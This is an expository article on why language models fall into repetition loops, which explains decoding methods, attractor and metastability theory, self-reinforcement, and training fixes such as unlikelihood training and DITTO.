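# Repetition loops in language models as collapse or cycles in hidden-state space

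## What a repetition loop is and where a model's state is kept

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Sometimes it repeats the same sentence until it hits the length limit. This is an example of a repetition loop, a stretch of generated text in which the same span, or the same content reworded, recurs without progress. According to one account, a loop means that the model's internal state has entered an attractor, a set of states that a system stays in once there and returns to after small disturbances. Testing this account requires first defining which texts count as loops and what the "state" of a language model is.

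Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) give a clear example of a repetition loop in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. They gave 1,000 tokens of text to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant, and let it continue with the randomness turned down. The model wrote about fifty tokens of passable philosophy, then a sentence that starts "The aestheticization of art is the tendency to understand the work of art" and ends by describing the work as something that matters mostly for how it looks. The next two sentences were identical to that one. The sentence is grammatical and on topic, and would pass unnoticed if it appeared once. Du and Tanaka-Ishii chose this run because its loop starts early and is easy to see, so it is tidier than many.

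### Kinds of loop

One pass through the repeated span is a cycle, and the number of tokens in it is the period. The shortest possible period is one. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) show a model continuing a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages. The model lists Spanish and Italian a few times, then repeats "Portuguese" until it reaches the length limit. Another of their examples repeats the short sentence "We're going to crash." The art sentence has a period of about thirty tokens. These are all verbatim loops, which repeat the same tokens in the same order.

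Numerical loops are verbatim loops made of digits. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, induced them with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that includes square roots and long divisions to many decimal places, where models tend to start repeating a block of digits. They distinguish numerical loops from what they call statement loops, in which sentences recur, because the two seem to start differently. A statement loop usually starts after the model fails to solve the problem and retries, with sentence after sentence beginning with "But" or "Wait". According to the paper, a numerical loop can start without such a failure, triggered just by a long calculation whose correct output repeats for a while, such as a run of zeros.

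In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same content in different words. Du and Tanaka-Ishii give two examples, both from continuations of an article on Heidegger. The first is nearly verbatim. The same sentence frame recurs with historicity, temporality and authenticity in turn, each "not just a matter of" something but fundamental to human existence. The second has no fixed frame. It repeats "Being-with" and "Being-in-the-world" in a long series of sentences that differ in syntax but add no new content.

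Reasoning models, which developers have trained further to write long chains of thought before answering, produce longer loops that contain more argument. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) follows the small reasoning model OpenThinker3-1.5B through a contest problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model kept re-deriving, in different words, the fact that each word is a sorted pair. Later it repeated one statement of that fact word for word and never stopped, so a semantic loop can precede a verbatim one in the same text. On another problem, the same model repeated a whole line of argument several times, making the same mistake, reaching a contradiction and starting over.

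Plenty of repetition is harmless or wanted. Songs have refrains, lists and program code reuse the same frame, and a user may ask for a word fifty times. Ordinary prose is repetitive too. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already occurred in the preceding 128. In a loop, the text stops making progress, which a count of repeated words does not measure directly. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model and then human reviewers to judge suspect responses, and labelled enumerations, brute-force searches, code and requested repeats as healthy. Numerical loops are the hardest to separate from legitimate output. LoopBench caps the requested precision at 500 digits so that a long calculation can be distinguished from an endless one.

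Loops also differ from the nonsense that models produce when randomness is too high. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue a news item about stranded whales with no restriction on the choice of words. The result mentions a migration of "umidauda", a creature that does not exist. Such text hardly repeats. It becomes nonsense because the model picks too many improbable words, and each one makes the context stranger for the next.

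### Generation and the model's state

The models discussed here are Transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The three that De Negri and colleagues studied have 32 layers each. At every token position, each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers), called the layer's hidden state at that position, and passes it to the layer above. A text of 1,000 tokens in a 32-layer model therefore has 32,000 hidden states.

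Positions influence each other through attention. A layer computes three vectors from the current position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all positions so far, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√D)V, where q is the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and D is the length of each vector. If an earlier key matches the current query well, the value at that position dominates the sum. Keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token adds one key and one value to the cache in every layer.

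Du and Tanaka-Ishii take the KV cache to be the model's state. This seems right in the narrow sense that the cache and the token just chosen fix the probabilities for the next token, and nothing else carries over from one step to the next. But the cache only grows, so the model can't literally cycle through the same states, even when the text repeats exactly. When a model begins its tenth pass through the art sentence, the cache is about 270 tokens longer than when it began the first. Individual hidden states, however, can return to earlier values or close to them.

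Researchers measure different things when they study a model's internal state. Duan and colleagues average the last layer's hidden states over a sentence for some of their analyses. De Negri and colleagues read one layer token by token. Du and Tanaka-Ishii use the list of next-token log-probabilities for their main measure, rather than the hidden states or the cache. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

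To compute those probabilities, the model turns the top layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then applies a softmax to the scores. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks a token. Suppose there are only three candidates, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

- Greedy decoding always takes the first.
- Sampling at temperature T divides the scores by T before the softmax, then draws at random. T = 1 leaves the probabilities alone, T = 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy.
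- Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p and rescales them. With p = 0.8 the third candidate drops out, and the other two get 0.67 and 0.33.

Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. It is the sum of −p log p over all candidates. For the original three probabilities it is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), at T = 0.5 it is 0.59, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy and makes the text more predictable. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) counted six-token windows in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, produced 1,337 such windows on genetics prompts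 at temperature 0.7 and 8,787 at 0.2, along with more repetition. Part of the rise in windows is arithmetic, because the measured probabilities already include the effect of temperature.

Once a loop is under way, entropy is close to zero, so random sampling rarely changes the repeated text. Duan and colleagues saw entropy drop abruptly at the start of loops in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. If every token of a thirty-token sentence has a probability of 0.999, sampling at T = 1 reproduces the sentence about 97% of the time.

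### Counting loops and fixing their onset

The most common measure of repetition comes from Welleck and colleagues. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of all n-grams).

Seq-rep-4 is good at detecting verbatim loops but can miss semantic ones entirely. The twelve tokens "we are lost . we are lost . we are lost .", with each full stop as a token, contain nine 4-grams. Only four are distinct, because every 4-gram from the fifth position on has occurred before, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. If two words change to give "we are lost . we are stuck . we are late .", all nine 4-grams are distinct and the score is zero, although the text is still repetitive. With 2-grams the score would be 1 − 8/11, or 0.27. In real output, the "Portuguese" loop scores 0.744 on 4-grams and the crash loop 0.787, while a passage in which a basketball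 player is named to one team after another, with a new date each time, scores only 0.277.

A score of this kind does not determine whether a given response is a loop, and papers use quite different yes-or-no rules to decide. Holtzman and colleagues looked at texts of up to 200 tokens and required a phrase of two or more tokens to occur at least three times at the end. Pipis and colleagues require a 30-gram to appear at least 20 times. A verbatim loop with a 30-token period satisfies the first rule after 90 tokens and the second only after 600. De Negri and colleagues count only repetition that lasts until the limit of 4,096 tokens, so they class a response that loops for a while and then finishes normally as healthy. Loop rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

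The onset, the token at which a loop begins, raises a similar problem. One convention puts it at the first token of the first cycle, and another puts it at the first token of the second cycle, where the text first repeats. In the twelve-token example, these are tokens 1 and 5. If a monitor raises an alarm at token 3, the alarm is two tokens late under the first convention and only detects the loop, but it is two tokens early under the second and counts as a warning. The two conventions differ by one period, which is trivial for "Portuguese", about thirty tokens for the art sentence, and possibly hundreds when the cycle is a whole failed argument.

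De Negri and colleagues use the first convention and point out that dating the onset later would make every alarm look earlier, so their choice is stricter for anyone who claims to predict loops. It is also slightly odd, because nothing has yet recurred at that moment and a reader of the text could not know that anything was wrong. Measures based only on the emitted tokens cannot detect the repetition until the first cycle is complete. The first token is also not always easy to find. Human reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the loops that the language-model judge had reported, but kept its onset for only 74% to 92% of those.

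### Early explanations

Loops became a research topic of their own in 2019, and the first explanations concerned decoding and training rather than internal states. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in repetition, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages. The rate was 28.94% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, and 0.36% with top-p sampling at p = 0.95.

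Holtzman and colleagues' explanation was that human text is not the most probable text. People avoid stating the obvious, so always searching for the most likely continuation produces text that no person would write. The measured perplexities support this explanation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options per token, and it was 12.38 for human text but 1.50 for greedy output. They also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, which later work calls self-reinforcement.

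Welleck and colleagues objected that changing the decoding method leaves the faulty probabilities in place, and they blamed the training objective. Standard training maximizes the likelihood of the token that actually came next. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, but standard training puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, and it never optimizes whole generated sequences. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and got a greedy seq-rep-4 of 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human text. They then added a penalty, −log(1 − p), on the probability p of tokens that had already appeared in the context, and fine-tuned with a similar penalty on n-grams that the model repeated in its own continuations. Greedy seq-rep-4 fell to 0.058, while perplexity on real text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72.

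Two models with the same architecture and almost the same predictive quality can differ greatly in repetition, with one repeating itself a lot and the other hardly at all. This is evidence against the idea that looping is inherent to Transformers. It is weaker evidence that the likelihood objective causes loops, because a penalty aimed directly at repeats would probably reduce them whatever caused them.

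Holtzman and colleagues were partly wrong in thinking that larger models with the same objective were unlikely to solve the problem. According to Pipis and colleagues, looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training texts are full of backtracking and second thoughts. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses to problems from a high-school mathematics contest, even when a response counts as looping only if the same 30-gram appears at least twenty times.

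## What it takes for a loop to be an attractor

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. For example, if the states are numbers and the rule is squaring, a system that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and on towards 0. Zero is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because the system returns to it after any small push. One is a fixed point too, but it is not an attractor, because the system approaches 0 if it starts at 0.99 and grows without limit if it starts at 1.01. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. For 0 under squaring, the basin is every number between −1 and 1.

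A limit cycle is an attractor whose states the system visits in the same order again and again. Under the rule x → x² − 1, the system can alternate between 0 and −1 forever. A start at 0.5 gives −0.75, −0.44, −0.81, −0.35, −0.88, −0.23 and approaches the same alternation. The rule x → −x also produces cycles, but they are not limit cycles because nearby paths don't converge on them. A start at 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and if something nudges the system from 0.5 to 0.6, it alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 from then on. A language model that only copied whatever it had last written would behave like the second rule. It would loop on any sentence, and after a disturbance it would loop on the disturbed version.

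Language models usually sample their next token, so the current state determines only the probabilities of the next state. A random process can never leave an absorbing state. It stays in a metastable state, which is a region of states, for a long time but eventually leaves. For example, if a fly has a 1% chance each minute of finding the open window, it stays in the room for 100 minutes on average. Someone who watches for ten minutes has about a 90% chance of not seeing it leave, and might conclude that it is trapped.

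### Which state has to recur

A loop is a cycle only if some state recurs, and a state has to contain everything that affects the future. The last token alone doesn't, because in the sentence about art that Qwen3-4B-Base repeated, "the" is followed by "tendency" in one place and "work" in another. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the window of the last L tokens gives a Markov process, in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next state, but the last token alone does not.

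A hidden state is a better candidate for the system's state, but it is still incomplete. The top layer's hidden state at the current position determines the probabilities of the next token, but at the following step attention also reads the keys and values of all earlier positions. Two equal hidden states can therefore lead to different texts, just as a pendulum at its lowest point can be moving left or right. Next-token probabilities carry even less information, since many contexts make the same word nearly certain. Recurrence of either is evidence of a cycle but not proof.

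In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) proves that the KV cache is an exact internal state, meaning that it gives the same next-token scores as rereading the whole text. If the cache is taken as the state, no loop is a cycle, because the cache only grows and so never returns to an earlier state. In GPT-2, the hidden states can also differ between repetitions, because the model adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The same word therefore enters the first layer as a different vector at position 100 than at position 130.

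Hidden states can converge even as the cache grows. Attention outputs a weighted average, and an average over forty copies of a sentence may differ little from one over thirty-nine. Suppose attention gave every token equal weight, and a 1,000-token prompt were followed by a repeating 30-token cycle. The prompt would hold 77% of the weight after ten cycles, 25% after a hundred and 3% after a thousand. Real attention weights are far from equal, but the example shows how the output could settle into a steady pattern. A claim that a single generation reaches an attractor is best read as meaning that its hidden states or next-token probabilities approach such a limit.

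### Why greedy text must eventually repeat

Exact recurrence becomes possible if the software keeps only the last L tokens as the model's input. Pakniyat proves that greedy decoding then always becomes periodic, unless it produces the end-of-text token first. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. With two possible tokens and a window of three, for example, there are eight different full windows, so at least two of any nine successive windows must be equal. Greedy decoding always produces the same next token from the same window, so the text after the second of these windows repeats what followed the first, and keeps repeating it forever.

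This proof is valid but explains very little about real loops. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow 50,000^1000 windows, or about 10^4699 (GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 and window of 1,024 allow about 10^4814). A machine writing a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^27. Even if each next token were an arbitrary function of the window, by the birthday argument the first repeated window would come after roughly the square root of 10^4699, or about 10^2350 tokens, whereas the art sentence repeated within a hundred tokens.

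The proof doesn't apply until the window is full, because until then each context is longer than the one before and none can recur. Many loops start long before that point. The proof also covers every deterministic model equally, including the one that Welleck and colleagues trained with a penalty on repeats. Pakniyat concludes that looping under greedy decoding is a direct consequence of deterministic equations on a finite state space. That seems too strong, because the finite state space guarantees only that some loop occurs eventually. An explanation of looping also needs to show why loops start so early.

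In the same setting, by contrast, no loop can be absorbing under sampling at any positive temperature. Softmax gives every token some probability, so L draws can turn any window into any other, leaving aside the end-of-text token. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the general result for models with a fixed-length context. If every context is reachable from every other and the process has no built-in period, the share of time it spends in each context settles to the same values wherever it starts, so a loop can be metastable at most.

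### Repetition in a one-word model

To get a theory with some grip on ordinary text, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, shrank the window to a single word. Their model has a matrix B, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. Whatever probability is left over in a row goes to the end-of-text token, which is the model's only absorbing state as long as it samples freely. They measure the tendency to repeat by what they call the average repetition probability,

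R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / sᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where s is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and each diagonal entry of B²ᵏ is the chance that a word comes round again after 2k steps. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k words has to run twice to count as a repetition. Dividing by sᵏ averages over the number of paths that k steps can take.

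Suppose a vocabulary has only two words. Each word ends the text with probability 0.1, leads to itself with probability 0.45, and leads to the other word with probability 0.45. R is then 0.68. If each word instead leads to the other with probability 0.8 and to itself with probability 0.1, R rises to 1.0. Despite its name, R is not a probability and can exceed one. Under greedy decoding, each word in this second case always leads to the other, so s is 1 and the sum is infinite.

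More uneven probabilities mean more repetition. Fu and colleagues conclude that top-p and top-k sampling can therefore make repetition worse at a fixed temperature, because they move probability from unlikely words to likely ones. On this view, variety comes from the random draw, and top-p and top-k only keep it from picking absurd words. In the paper's experiment with a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the share of repeated n-grams was 0.733 with greedy decoding and 0.092 with unrestricted sampling.

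Fu and colleagues' other main result concerns high-inflow words, which many other words predict with high probability. If "involved", "located" and "interested" all lead strongly to "in", then a text that has left "in" soon returns to it, and a loop can form. They argue that high inflow contributes to repetition and that a word's frequency alone does not. To reduce repetition, they merged strongly linked pairs, such as "involved in", into single tokens before training. This lowered the share of repeated n-grams to 0.156, compared with 0.215 for temperature sampling on the ordinary vocabulary. But human raters scored the method 3.40 on repetition, close to the 3.34 they gave greedy decoding, with 120 texts for each. The sample they print from the method is also still repetitive. It describes a battalion that deployed to Iraq in March 1971 and then took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom four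 times, in April, January, March and April of that year.

The one-word model can't account for the loops in the previous section. Under greedy decoding it could never produce the art sentence, because the same word would always follow "the". Its probabilities also don't depend on how often a loop has already run, so the tenth pass is exactly as likely to continue as the second. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that use the whole context, but they assume that each step's probabilities deviate from the fixed matrix by independent random errors that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because it consistently raises the probabilities of the transitions in the loop.

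### Leaving a loop under sampling

How long a sampled loop lasts depends on how the chance of leaving it changes from one cycle to the next. Let eₖ be the probability that the model leaves during cycle k, given that it was still in the loop when the cycle began. The chance of staying for n cycles is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), and the chance of never leaving is the limit of this product as n grows. Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), the product is at most exp(−(e₁ + … + eₙ)). If the sum grows without bound, the product goes to zero and the model is certain to leave. If the sum stays finite and no eₖ equals 1, the limit is positive and some runs never leave.

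- With eₖ = 0.02 on every cycle, escape is certain and the mean stay is 1/0.02 = 50 cycles. The chance of lasting 50 cycles is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.
- With eₖ = 1/(k+1), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(n+1) after n cycles. Escape is again certain, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit. The mean stay is infinite, though, since a few runs last enormously long. Only 2% last 50 cycles.
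- With eₖ = 1/(k+1)², the product after n cycles is (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which approaches one half. A quarter of runs leave in the first cycle and another quarter later, and half never leave. After 50 cycles, 51% are still looping.

Short experiments can easily mislead. A loop with a constant 2% chance of escape per cycle lasts 50 cycles on average, while a loop with eₖ = 1/(k+1) has an infinite mean stay. Yet until about cycle 280, the first loop is more likely to be still running. With a period of thirty tokens, 280 cycles take 8,400 tokens, about twice the limit that De Negri and colleagues used. Within such a limit, only measuring how eₖ changes can distinguish the two loops.

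*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) applies the same mathematics to the end-of-text token to determine whether a language model's texts end. If the token's probability at step t is 1/(t+1), the probabilities over all steps have an infinite sum and every text ends. If it is 1/(eᵗ + 1), where e is here the base of natural logarithms, the sum is finite and about 60% of texts never end.

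Holtzman and colleagues' observation that a repeated phrase gains probability suggests that eₖ falls as a loop goes on. But under unrestricted sampling it can't fall all the way to zero. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that if a model's hidden states stay within fixed bounds, the probability of the end-of-text token always stays above some constant ξ. The chance of writing t tokens without ending is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows. Transformers' hidden states are usually bounded because layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size. The same reasoning applies to any token, since bounded hidden states mean bounded scores, so every loop in such a model is metastable.

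In practice, the loop may still last a very long time, because the constant can be tiny. If the chance of leaving the loop settles at one in a billion per token, the loop lasts a billion tokens on average. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes editing the KV cache to stop loops, describes them as a self-reinforcing, low-entropy regime that is difficult to escape. That description fits a metastable state with a very small eₖ and does not require an attractor in the strict sense.

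Truncated decoding can reduce the chance of escaping a loop to exactly zero. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for example, keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has more than 90% of the probability. If every token in a thirty-token cycle has a probability of 0.95, with one rival at 0.05, and these probabilities don't change, this sampler never leaves the cycle.

| Decoding | Chance of leaving in one cycle | Mean stay |
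|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 79% | 1.3 cycles |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 8% | 13 cycles |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | unlimited |
| Greedy | 0 | unlimited |

Sampling from the model's full distribution would end this loop almost at once, but top-p sampling makes it permanent. If the repeated token has a probability of only 0.85 at even one position in the cycle and a rival has 0.15, top-p keeps both, and the model leaves the loop in 15% of cycles. Top-k sampling with k of two or more always keeps a second candidate, so the model can always leave the loop, though top-k may exclude the end-of-text token indefinitely.

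Welleck and colleagues prove that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can all produce endless text from a model that gives endless text a probability of zero. Their proof constructs a small network that always ranks the end-of-text token last, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. For top-k and top-p, they propose keeping that token among the candidates at every step, which restores the guarantee that the text ends. A loop that is absorbing under top-p can therefore be brief under plain sampling, so a claim that a model is trapped needs to specify the decoder.

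### Temperature as a phase transition

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, tested whether a sharp boundary separates the repetitive text produced at low temperatures from the nonsense produced at high ones. They sampled at least 10,000 texts per setting from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, without top-k or top-p. They then replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At T = 0.4 the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance grew. At T = 1.6 it died away quickly. Near T = 1 it declined slowly, as a power of the distance, as it does in human text. They concluded that the model undergoes a phase transition at about T = 1, a sharp change in overall behaviour like a magnet's loss of magnetism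 when heated. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and small models of five other languages behaved similarly.

Nakaishi and colleagues also looked for periods in the texts' power spectrum, which breaks a sequence down into regular oscillations. A text that repeats every p words produces peaks at the frequencies 1/p, 2/p and so on. Below the transition, the number of peaks grew in proportion to the length of the texts. The researchers contrast this sharply with a limit cycle, which has a fixed set of periods. But the spectrum is an average over thousands of texts, each with its own period, and longer texts leave room for longer periods, so any single text may still run through one simple cycle. The finding is therefore evidence against one loop that all texts fall into, but it is compatible with a great many separate loops. This variety of periods developed during training. After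 128 training steps, most texts repeated a single word, as in "the the the", and the number of peaks began to grow with text length only around step 1,000.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026) have since questioned how general the transition is. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, they built an artificial language from a fixed tree of grammatical rules and could compute the exact probability of every next token. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition, so a power law near T = 1 is weak evidence for a critical point. This result doesn't contradict the levelling-off that Nakaishi and colleagues saw at low temperatures, because the grammar has no trained network and nothing like self-reinforcement in it. Kühn and Rosenow also mention that an earlier study by Bahamondes put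 the onset of deterministic behaviour in GPT-2 near T = 0.1, ten times lower, which suggests that the studies are not all measuring the same change.

According to Kühn and Rosenow, researchers still disagree about whether language models operate near a critical temperature. Nakaishi and colleagues acknowledge that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below T = 1. They suggest that text generated at any temperature other than the critical one stays natural only up to a certain length, and that in these models this length is greater than practical tasks require.

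### Cycles across repeated calls

The clearest limit cycles in work on language models come from a different kind of system, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a whole text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each call received only the instruction and the latest version. The state is therefore just the text, which can recur exactly, and no cache carries over between rounds.

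The versions tended to alternate between two forms. Wang and colleagues measured this as one minus the average edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between each version and the one two rounds earlier. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a two-step cycle. A comparison of all pairs of rounds gives better evidence, because even-numbered versions resembled each other and so did odd-numbered ones. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports an exact two-step cycle. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly turned "We begin with a prologue." into "We start with a prologue." and back again.

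Wang and colleagues also tried to disrupt the cycle by editing 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym replacements, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 with swapped words. For comparison, a direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68, which would correspond to a score of about 0.32. The alternation also continued when the prompt or model changed from round to round. This is reasonable evidence that the text returns to the cycle after small disturbances, though it comes from only 300 English paragraphs.

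The cycle is less robust to randomness than these results suggest. In their standard set-up, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable, which makes the process nearly deterministic. When they chose among the candidates at random, the output was less periodic. Geng and colleagues started from 450 sentences and ran 50 rounds. Greedy decoding typically entered a fixed point or short cycle after a few rounds, but sampling at temperature 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences before any exact repeat.

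These cycles have a different cause from loops within a single generation. Each paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the previous input is already a good paraphrase of the current text, so returning to it is an easy way to satisfy the instruction. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous version and required something different from both, the period became three. A runaway continuation has no such instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute their cycles to self-reinforcement, but each call starts without the earlier copies, so those copies can't make a repeated span more probable. The experiments show that language models can take part in limit cycles, but not whether hidden states follow one when a model gets stuck on a sentence.

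### Tests for a loop within one generation

Persistence is the easiest property to check and to overrate. Under greedy decoding or top-p sampling, a loop may persist only because the decoder excludes the tokens that would end it, so the test should use plain sampling. Lasting until a token limit is also not enough to show that a loop is an attractor. A limit of 4,096 tokens allows about 137 passes through a thirty-token cycle, and a loop with a 0.1% chance of escape per cycle has an 87% chance of lasting that long. It is better to multiply the probabilities of the repeated tokens over one cycle. One minus the product is the chance that sampling departs from the exact wording in that cycle, and it can be calculated before any departure occurs. This overstates the chance of real escape, because the model may change a word and then return to the same sentence.

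A loop is an attractor only if the model returns to it after a small disturbance, which repetition alone doesn't show. An experimenter can test this by forcing a wrong token into the loop, or adding noise to a hidden state, and comparing the run with an undisturbed copy. A forced token stays in the KV cache, so the full state can't return, and the comparison has to be between texts or hidden states. If the old sentence resumes, the loop behaves like an attractor. If the model repeats the altered sentence instead, it behaves like the rule x → −x, where changing the size of x produces a different cycle. The experimenter should also report the size of the disturbance, because a large enough one can move the model out of an attractor.

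The remaining requirement is a basin, meaning that many different starting states lead to the same attractor. If a thousand prompts each end in a different loop, they show that the model tends to repeat itself, but not that the loops share an attractor. A shared attractor might be a region of hidden states that loops with quite different wording all enter. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) offers a hint of this from six runs that ended in repetition. In each run, the model's internal activations moved by a different route from a region typical of ordinary text into one typical of repetition, and largely stayed there. The paper calls this "attractor-like". Six runs are too few to map a basin, and repeated text might occupy its own region without that region drawing in nearby states. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to start the model from states just outside the region and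 count how many end up inside.

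## How a repeated span draws attention and probability to itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how probable a sentence becomes when the context already contains one, ten or a hundred copies of it. This indicates how the chance of leaving a loop changes as the loop continues. They wanted to explain why models repeat sentences more often than people do. Only about 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia text repeat the previous one, but a model trained on that text often got stuck on a sentence under greedy decoding. Given a passage about a lunar crater, it repeatedly wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands".

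### Copies in the context

The model had 750 million parameters and the same design that Welleck and colleagues had used. Instead of waiting for it to loop, Xu and colleagues built the loops by hand. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges.", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and calculated three averages for each successive copy:

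- the probability of its tokens;
- the share of its tokens that were more probable than in the first copy;
- the share that were more probable and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. The average probability in each set then rose almost steadily as copies accumulated, before levelling off. This is the self-reinforcement that Holtzman and colleagues had noticed, and it happens even with gibberish. One of the random strings begins "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine", and after enough copies the model gave "rounds" a much higher probability at its position in the string.

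The effect is stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Real sentences gained probability faster than random strings and levelled off higher. When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started with higher probability also ended with higher probability. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to the effect, since it generates sentences that were probable from the start.

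The researchers inserted the copies themselves, so the copies cause the rise, and it can't come from models looping only on sentences they already favoured. But the set-up is artificial. Real loops often contain stray tokens or small changes of wording, which is one reason Xu and colleagues gave for not measuring them directly. They did check the crater loop, which the model had produced on its own, and found that the probability of "located" rose in the same way.

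### How close to certainty the rise comes

As the previous section explained, plain sampling eventually escapes any loop in a Transformer with bounded hidden states. How long that takes depends on the level at which the token probabilities stop rising. Xu and colleagues describe this plateau only as a "ceiling value", which can be extremely high for likely sentences. Small differences near 1 matter a lot because the model has to reproduce every token to complete a cycle. If a sentence has L tokens with an average probability of a, the chance of reproducing it exactly is at most aᴸ. Averages of 0.99 and 0.999 look the same on a graph that runs from zero to one, but a thirty-token loop at 0.99 lasts at most about 4 cycles on average before its wording changes, while one at 0.999 could last 34.

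The curves don't show whether escaping the loop takes a few cycles or a few million. Under greedy decoding, the height of the plateau hardly matters, because the loop continues as long as each repeated token ranks first.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why sampling reduces repetition. Sampled sentences start out less probable, so they reinforce themselves less. A random draw can also produce a word that was not in the earlier copies. If the model has written "I love oranges." five times and then writes "I hate", the context contains no earlier "I hate" for it to continue, so the reinforcement stops.

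### Training the effect away

To reduce looping, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reverse self-reinforcement. Their method, DITTO, fills the context with copies of one sentence and applies to each token the loss

−log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|),

where pₙ is the token's probability in copy n. The loss is smallest when pₙ equals λpₙ₋₁. With λ = 0.5, each copy should be half as probable, token by token, as the one before. After 10,000 updates, alternating with ordinary training, the probabilities fell quickly as copies accumulated.

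The table compares 100-word greedy continuations from this model, the ordinary model, and a model trained with the two penalties of Welleck and colleagues.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Do copies still raise probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | Yes |
| Penalties of Welleck and colleagues | 7.6% | 0.05% | Yes |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | No |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

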